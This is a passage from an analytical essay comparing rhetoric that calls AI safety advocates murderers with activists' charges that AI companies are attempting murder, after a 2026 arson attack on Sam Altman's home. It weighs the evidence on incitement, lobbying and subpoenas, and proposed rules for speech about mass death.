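Marcus is a credible witness to what he read about himself, but without the investor's words nobody can judge whether the investor meant a serious call for violence, a tasteless joke or a metaphor. The post also doesn't give the investor's reason. Marcus annoys investors mainly by saying that the industry's products don't work as well as the industry claims, which could cost investors money. An investor might be furious about that without believing that Marcus was delaying a cure for cancer.

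As far as their reported words show, none of the people in these cases cited the charge that slowing AI development costs lives. Someone may still have threatened a campaigner or legislator on those grounds without the threat being reported. An emailed threat usually becomes public only if the recipient or the police disclose it, and many recipients keep quiet to avoid encouraging others.

### Subpoenas, lobbying and election money

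In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit by Musk at the time, and said it wanted to find out whether he was funding or directing its critics. One of the nonprofits, Encode, had supported a California bill on AI safety. In October its lawyer Nathan Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena for his private messages with California legislators and others. He accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

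He may be right about the motive. A small charity has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and its staff may hesitate to criticise the company again. But the recipient can ask a judge to narrow or dismiss the subpoena, while the target of a firebomb has no such recourse. If OpenAI misused the procedure, it was unfair to its critics, but that is a different kind of wrong from threatening to hurt them.

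Critics of the industry have also faced well-funded opposition in elections. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. That November it chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that requires developers of frontier AI to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

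All of this is lawful, and it is how someone who sincerely believes the charge that slowing AI kills people ought to fight a regulation. Safety advocates also have money to spend, though less. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want AI regulated.

Companies can also lobby legislators directly. After the attack on his home, Altman wrote that people must work within the democratic process, "even though it will be messy". Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* replied that OpenAI had fought legislatures' attempts to regulate AI "at every turn", citing SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of the largest models. Altman wasn't contradicting himself, since lobbying is part of the democratic process. But Platformer argues that people are much less likely to turn to violence if they believe they can restrain AI companies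 through votes and laws. If so, a company that wins every legislative battle may make its own employees a little less safe. This is plausible, though there is no direct evidence for it in the firebombing case, and it wouldn't excuse an attacker.

### How much do the counts prove?

If the full record for some year contained one attack by a person who feared extinction and none by a person who blamed safety advocates for preventable deaths, the difference would be far too small to show that doom rhetoric is more dangerous than that accusation.

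If attacks of a certain kind happen at random around a long-run average, a year with one attack is consistent with a true average of about 0.03 to 5.6 attacks per year, using the usual 95 percent range. A year with no attacks is consistent with any average up to about 3.7. The two ranges overlap almost completely, so both kinds of rhetoric could be equally dangerous, or the one with no attacks could be more dangerous. If they were equally dangerous, a single attack would be equally likely to come from either side. The chance that every attack came from people who feared extinction would fall to 1 in 32 only after five attacks.

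Warnings of AI catastrophe also reach more people than the murder charge. Altman, Musk and the leaders of Anthropic have all warned the public about catastrophic risks from AI, and Abrams describes a documentary whose trailer shows one industry figure after another predicting disaster. Jacob Coxon's resignation post reached a huge audience. Few prominent people have repeated Andreessen's murder accusation since 2023. If doom rhetoric reaches ten times as many people, and listeners to either message are equally unlikely to become violent, there is a ten in eleven chance that the first attack will come from someone who fears extinction.

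That calculation can be used to defend the message's effect per listener, but not its total effect. If the aim is to prevent attacks, a message that reaches ten times as many people matters ten times as much. A speaker with a larger audience therefore has more reason to be careful, even if what they say is no more inflammatory.

Some attacks on AI companies would probably happen anyway. Abrams mentions Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who sent bombs to people for nearly 20 years because he wanted to destroy modern technology. He started in the 1970s, decades before most people had heard the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Altman is now one of the best-known technology executives in the world, and famous people attract disturbed attackers. Someone who had never heard of superintelligence might have attacked the same house for a different reason, and nobody knows whether Moreno-Gama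 would have found another cause.

The press also covers the two sides unevenly. The attack on a billionaire's home led to surveillance pictures, an FBI affidavit and months of court reports, while the alleged call for violence against Marcus led to a short post that another writer happened to quote. Princeton's database records incidents involving local officials, so it can't show whether AI executives receive more threats than the campaigners who oppose them. A fair comparison would require asking people at AI companies, safety groups and legislators' offices the same questions about the threats they had received over the same period and the reasons the senders gave.

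A fair comparison of the two sides would also have to account for their other options. Investors who think a slowdown would be deadly can give millions of dollars to a super PAC, and a company can hire lobbyists or send its lawyers after its critics. Moreno-Gama was a part-time pizzeria worker. Most people with that little power never attack anybody, so his lack of influence doesn't explain what he allegedly did. But if powerful people on one side rarely resort to violence, that may be because they have better ways to get what they want. Their restraint would be weak evidence of how a desperate parent of a sick child would react to hearing that safety advocates are murderers.

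## Are the two kinds of rhetoric judged by the same standard?

Within two days of the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, people were arguing about whose words had caused it. Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Hardly anyone mentioned Andreessen, who two and a half years earlier had called deaths from slowing AI a form of murder.

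### The argument over blame

Tan made the accusation at greatest length. He described the firebombing, the shooting at an Indianapolis councilman's house and the threat that closed OpenAI's offices in November 2025 as "the predictable endpoint of a specific ideology". In his account, three groups made warnings of extinction look respectable: donors, who spent more than a billion dollars on them; newspapers, which printed them because they attract readers; and politicians, who took them up because panic is useful to them. His main evidence was Stop AI's phrase about OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". He wrote that Moreno-Gama read it and concluded that he should kill Altman.

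Tan offers no evidence that Moreno-Gama had read that phrase, though Moreno-Gama had posted on Stop AI's forum and may well have seen it. The note left in Indianapolis was about data centres, not extinction. Tan also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's statement in Time that "the most likely result" of building superhuman AI in anything like present circumstances is that everyone dies. Tan then adds, "Not probably. Not maybe. Everyone," even though "most likely" means "probably".

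He also says PauseAI had given Moreno-Gama six "community roles" and deleted his messages after the attack. PauseAI says Moreno-Gama had no role in the group. Both statements about his role could be true, because a "role" on Discord is a label on a user's account, and many forums let people pick their own. The Decoder (2026) reports that a moderator began deleting the messages as part of the usual process for banning someone, then stopped after realising that investigators might need them.

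Some of Tan's other evidence is harder to dismiss. He says a spokesperson for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, said on camera that people should walk to the AI labs and "burn them down". He also says a PauseAI leader said an Anthropic researcher "deserves whatever is coming to her". If he quotes them fairly, the call for arson is clearly wrong, and it doesn't take a theory of rhetoric to see that.

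Wes Martin made a similar case in *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (RealClearMarkets, 2026). He quoted the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility. But Martin also noticed that Moreno-Gama's writing repeated Dario Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and his estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI goes very badly. Martin says Amodei bears no responsibility for the violence, which seems right. If so, people aren't responsible for an attack just because the attacker borrowed their words, and anyone who blames Yudkowsky needs a further reason.

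OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, was vaguer. Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*, quotes him as saying that some of the conversation about AI is "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Lehane complained about two extremes: people who promise everyone a beach house and time to paint watercolours, and "doomers" with a dark view of humanity. He criticised the optimists for promising too much, not for accusing anybody of murder.

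Some of OpenAI's technical staff publicly disagreed with him, according to The News International's *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. One of them, Wolfe, accepted that "a small number of bad actors" may have encouraged the violence, but thought it was bad for public debate to "lump all AI critics together" and suggest they shouldn't voice their concerns. Wolfe wanted OpenAI to earn trust by being honest about the risks.

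Altman was more conciliatory than most of the people who defended him. Fortune (2026) reported that he posted a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would dissuade the next attacker. He called fear about AI justified and said that "we should de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". The New World (2026) took this as an appeal to both sides, and the word "we" supports that interpretation.

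Altman had also mentioned an "incendiary article" from a few days earlier. That week the New Yorker had published an investigation of him. *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) describes it as full of anonymous testimony that he is deceitful. According to The AI Daily Brief, Altman later said that "incendiary" was a poor word choice and that it had been a tough day. He was right to take the word back, because a magazine has to be able to ask whether a powerful man tells the truth, even in a week when somebody attacks him.

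Platformer found Altman's call for calm unconvincing because in 2015 he had called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he, Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gizmodo made the same complaint about AI executives generally, and suspected that their warnings had been partly a sales tactic.

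This is a good reply to anyone who wants people to stop talking about extinction, but a weaker one to someone who objects to the word "murder". Altman warned that a technology might kill people, not that anybody was trying to kill them. He could still believe everything he wrote in 2015 and reasonably object when activists accuse his company of attempted murder. Lehane also blurred this distinction, since his remark could apply to a careful estimate of the probability of catastrophe as easily as to a threat.

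### Who addressed Andreessen's sentence?

Tan, Krishnan, Lehane and Martin all criticised the way opponents of AI talk, and none of them mentioned Andreessen's manifesto. This is hardly a fault in Lehane's case, because he was talking about a fire at his employer's house, and nobody is known to have attacked a regulator because of the manifesto.

Tan's silence is harder to excuse, because his own case included an objection to the murder accusation. He wrote that telling a national audience that AI developers are attempting murder "is not harmless hyperbole". If so, telling a national audience that slowing AI is murder isn't harmless either. Krishnan was even better placed to notice the parallel. According to the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks the business ties of American officials, he was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz from 2021 until November 2024, so he was working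 there when the firm published the manifesto on its website. This doesn't show that he agreed with it, and employees aren't answerable for everything their employer publishes.

The AI Daily Brief's survey of reactions to the attack also lists Andreessen among those who blamed the safety movement's rhetoric.

Zvi condemned both kinds of accusation. He wrote that accelerationists have at times threatened opponents of AI or called for violence against them, reasoning that AI can cure disease, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. "The rhetoric is the same all around," he concluded. He doesn't say who made these threats or when, so readers can't tell whether he means a serious campaign or a few angry posts. But if he is right, some people have already treated the charge that delay kills as a reason for violence. He does name Andreessen, but for a different post, which he groups with implicit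 calls for violence and demands to jail opponents for what they say.

Zvi also criticized his own side. He called a statement by Stop AI's Guido Reichstadter "quite bad" and said PauseAI still wasn't taking the effects of its rhetoric seriously enough.

### Rules for talking about mass death

Zvi proposes a list of things to stop saying, even for speakers who think they are accurate:

- that someone is a "murderer" or "evil", and above all a "mass murderer" or "child murderer"
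- "what did you expect?", after an attack
- that the AI companies "brought this on themselves"
- that violence is the "inevitable result" of nobody stopping the companies

Zvi makes an exception for people who are legally murderers. He also says people may state a probability of catastrophe or call a very capable AI a weapon of mass destruction, if that is what they believe. They may say that one event will follow from another if they are more than about 90 percent sure. Under this rule, anyone who believes that building superintelligence would kill everyone should say so. He describes this as "Not moral blame. Cause and effect", and contrasts it with calling everyone who tries to build superintelligence a mass murderer.

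The LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* gives one reason to avoid a word even if you think it is true. Telling two groups that they are enemies makes them more likely to act like enemies, whether or not you were right. The effect is small for a private remark to a colleague but can be large for a popular post addressed to one side's leader. The post's example is Yudkowsky telling Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could.

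Several readers disagreed. One said that people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity "absolutely are enemies", and that no compromise with them is possible. Another worried that people who choose their words to keep the peace will hide facts that policymakers need, such as how much the leaders of rival AI companies dislike each other. This second objection is a serious reason not to withhold facts, but it has less force against dropping "murderer", because a speaker can report everything a company has done without that word.

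A reader who defended the post said that someone called a murderer may decide he has nothing left to lose morally, and that people who might have changed his mind may conclude that they can't. A regulator whom accelerationists call a murderer has just as little reason to listen to their evidence about driverless cars. Someone else suggested "mass manslaughterer" as a more accurate term for AI developers, since manslaughter doesn't require an intention to kill. Even that term is premature, because manslaughter still requires a death.

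A reader of Astral Codex Ten proposed another rule in the discussion of Scott Alexander's essay *Against "Stochastic Terrorism"*. People who accuse someone of conduct that might lead others to attack him, such as killing 700,000 people, have "a particular moral duty" to check their facts and assumptions. The public needs to hear such an accusation if it's true, but a false one may get an innocent person hurt. Others replied that people should always check their facts. The reader agreed, but said that the effort should grow with the harm a mistake could do.

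Neither murder accusation satisfies this rule. Andreessen gave no estimate of how many people a slowdown would kill and no reason to think that those responsible intended the deaths. Stop AI gave no evidence that OpenAI wants people dead.

Alexander's essay is about a different question, whether "stochastic terrorism" is a useful idea. In *Dismantling "Stochastic Terrorism"*, elevin11 says Alexander argues comprehensively against it, and agrees with him that the term doesn't work when people use it to blame ordinary debate for isolated crimes. A writer quoted by Zvi calls the idea unfalsifiable and says Democrats used it against Republicans who criticised a congresswoman, the right then used it against people protesting about immigration raids, and now the AI industry's defenders use it against safety advocates.

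*Queer Theory, Political Economy, and Life Beyond the State* (Vogel, 2024) defends the term against a similar complaint by the writer Ben Burgis, that nobody applies it to their own side. Vogel, who describes himself as an antifascist researcher, thinks the inconsistency is only superficial. He may be right about some cases, but the dispute over AI seems much closer to Burgis's description. *Stochastic terrorism* (Angove, 2024) offers a definition that can help, describing the speakers as influential people who demonise a target. Andreessen is more influential than Stop AI, though Stop AI has the clearer target. Nobody has shown that either phrase inspired an attack.

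Some speech close to this line is plainly dangerous. A reader of Alexander's essay mentioned the Nuremberg Files, a website that published identifying details of abortion providers. It circulated on message boards where others wrote that abortion was murder and that killing providers would be virtuous. Many people sincerely call abortion murder and would never hurt anyone, but the website was much worse because it told readers whom to look for.

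In an essay, elevin11 proposes to punish only explicit endorsements of violence and explicit "eliminationist" bigotry, which implies that some group has no right to exist safely. The only punishment would be that people shun the speaker until he makes amends. This rule is easy to apply fairly because it ignores hints and subtext. It would cover the call to burn down the labs but not Andreessen's sentence or Stop AI's phrase, since neither of those endorses violence or denies a group's right to exist. The rule therefore doesn't help anyone who thinks false accusations of murder are a problem in themselves.

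### Apocalypse and Antichrist

Abrams, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, objects to apocalyptic language of any kind. She argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and support more extreme acts, because ordinary moral rules no longer seem to apply. She cites the Islamic State, which used a vision of the end times to recruit fighters and justify its brutality. Her examples closer to AI are Moreno-Gama and the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. The group's leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and violence as a way to stop it. Abrams doesn't say that any of the six worked on AI.

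She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 percent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That is well over 100 million people, and almost none of them attack anybody, so the belief alone can't make violence very likely.

Unlike Tan, Abrams puts much of the responsibility on the industry's leaders. Besides Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic, she mentions Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of the software company Palantir. In a series of lectures in San Francisco in 2025, she writes, he warned of a luddite Antichrist and a possible Armageddon. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is the great deceiver who appears before the end of the world, and a luddite is someone who opposes new technology.

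Abrams gives Thiel one sentence and treats him as another person warning of doom. But Altman and Musk fear what AI might do, while Thiel's luddite Antichrist is a danger that comes from opposing technology. Of all her examples, this one is closest to Andreessen's charge. It goes further in one respect, because a listener who took Thiel literally might see a campaigner for a moratorium as a servant of absolute evil, rather than as a human criminal whom a court could try. Perhaps few people would take it that way, since a lecture on theology leaves more room for metaphor than an accusation of murder does.

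She advises leaders to be open about the risks but to base what they say "on facts and not fear". This doesn't help a speaker who believes the facts are frightening. It also wouldn't cover Andreessen's sentence, because he predicts no apocalypse. He is talking about individual patients dying of ordinary diseases, and a rule against doomsday talk wouldn't stop anyone from calling those deaths murder.

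### Three texts, one set of questions

For a fair test of both sides, the table applies the same six questions to Andreessen's two sentences on AI and death, Stop AI's phrase as Tan quotes it, and the thesis of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Question | Andreessen's passage | Stop AI's phrase | The book's thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim supported? | Plausible that some delays cost lives; no support for "any" or for "murder" | Serious arguments for a risk; none for an intent to kill | Argued at book length, but experts disagree widely |
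| Is anyone named? | No | Yes, OpenAI | No |
| Does it impute wickedness? | Yes, but the manifesto partly takes it back | Yes | No |
| Does it urge action? | Build AI and persuade opponents | Hinder OpenAI through protest | Ban superintelligence worldwide |
| Does the speaker disavow violence? | Not explicitly | Yes, elsewhere | Yes for private violence; no for enforcing a treaty |
| How much power and reach? | Great wealth, political influence and a large audience | A small group | A large audience, little formal power |

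The table's entry on wickedness for Andreessen is the most open to dispute. Later in the manifesto he wrote that his enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. Readers who get that far learn that he doesn't want anyone to hate safety advocates, and he deserves some credit for that.

But Andreessen can't both call the deaths murder and exempt the people who slow AI. Murder depends largely on the killer's state of mind, so if those people aren't bad, the deaths aren't murder. The exemption also appears far from the accusation, and people quote the accusation without it, as 404 Media did in its headline. *Billionaire 'techno-optimist' Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reports that a month after publishing the exemption he was "furious at the AI 'doomer' movement", which is made up of people.

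Stop AI disavows violence, which Andreessen doesn't discuss. He says that his opponents aren't bad, but Stop AI doesn't say that OpenAI's staff are decent people. The group acted on its promise of non-violence when a co-founder who had turned against that principle disappeared in November 2025. It warned the security teams of the big AI companies and published a statement, which Techdirt reprinted. Those actions should count for more than a sentence in a manifesto, but they don't make the charge of "attempted murder" true.

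Naming a target matters because an angry listener can act only against somebody he can find. Stop AI's phrase is clearly the more dangerous on this point, because OpenAI has a street address and a famous chief executive and "deceleration" has neither. Andreessen's list of enemies is not entirely abstract, though. It includes "trust and safety" and "tech ethics", which are the names of real departments, and the people who work in them will have recognised themselves.

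One can also dispute the book's good marks. Its title doesn't include "probably", and a parent who reads that everyone will die may be more frightened by that than by anything Andreessen wrote. Zvi's rule allows the title if the two writers are sure enough, but their certainty isn't evidence that the forecast is right. Forecasters can at best give their reasons and say how confident they are, and Yudkowsky's sentence in Time, which includes "most likely", does this better than the title. The table's cell about wickedness covers only the book's thesis. Yudkowsky's remark to Hegseth would get a worse mark, because it is about the character of the heads of AI companies and not just what their products might do.

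His disavowal of violence is qualified too. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he rejects private attacks but defends lawful force, which under his proposed treaty could include bombing an illegal data centre. Defending lawful force need not cancel the disavowal, though some readers will think it does. Nearly everyone who supports a law accepts that the police may enforce it, and Andreessen presumably doesn't think himself violent for wanting the police to protect his property.

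Andreessen faces a stricter standard because he has more power. A careless sentence from a billionaire whose firm helps fund election campaigns can have more effect than one from a small protest group. However, nobody is known to have acted on his sentence, and readers may take a rich man's manifesto less personally than a group's explanation of why it is sitting in front of a gate.

The two murder phrases do about equally badly on support and wickedness, the questions that concern the accusation itself. Someone who condemns Stop AI's wording and excuses Andreessen's, or the reverse, has to rely on some other difference, such as naming or power, and should say which. The book's thesis is different because it doesn't call anyone a murderer, though people can still attack it as false, overconfident or frightening.

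### The same stakes without the accusation

Both sides could drop the word and keep nearly everything they care about. Andreessen could have written:

*Slowing AI may delay treatments and safer cars, and some people who would have lived will die, so anyone who proposes a delay should say how many deaths they expect and what the delay will achieve.*

And Stop AI could have said that its protest was meant to:

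*slow OpenAI down, because it is building a technology that could kill everyone, and the people at risk never agreed to it.*

The new version of Andreessen's sentence is harder to dismiss than the original, because a safety advocate can reject "a form of murder" as a slur but has to answer a request for a number. Stop AI has already come close to a similar version of its own charge in the document that accused OpenAI of "knowingly risking everyone's lives". The accusation is still harsh, but OpenAI can answer it by arguing that the risk is small or worth taking.

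Some activists will think this too polite. One reader of the post on enmity wrote that nobody will believe you are really worried if you can't bring yourself to use the word "enemy" for people who might kill everyone. Yet the researcher Jacob Coxon accused his former employers only of gambling with people's lives, and tens of millions viewed his post.
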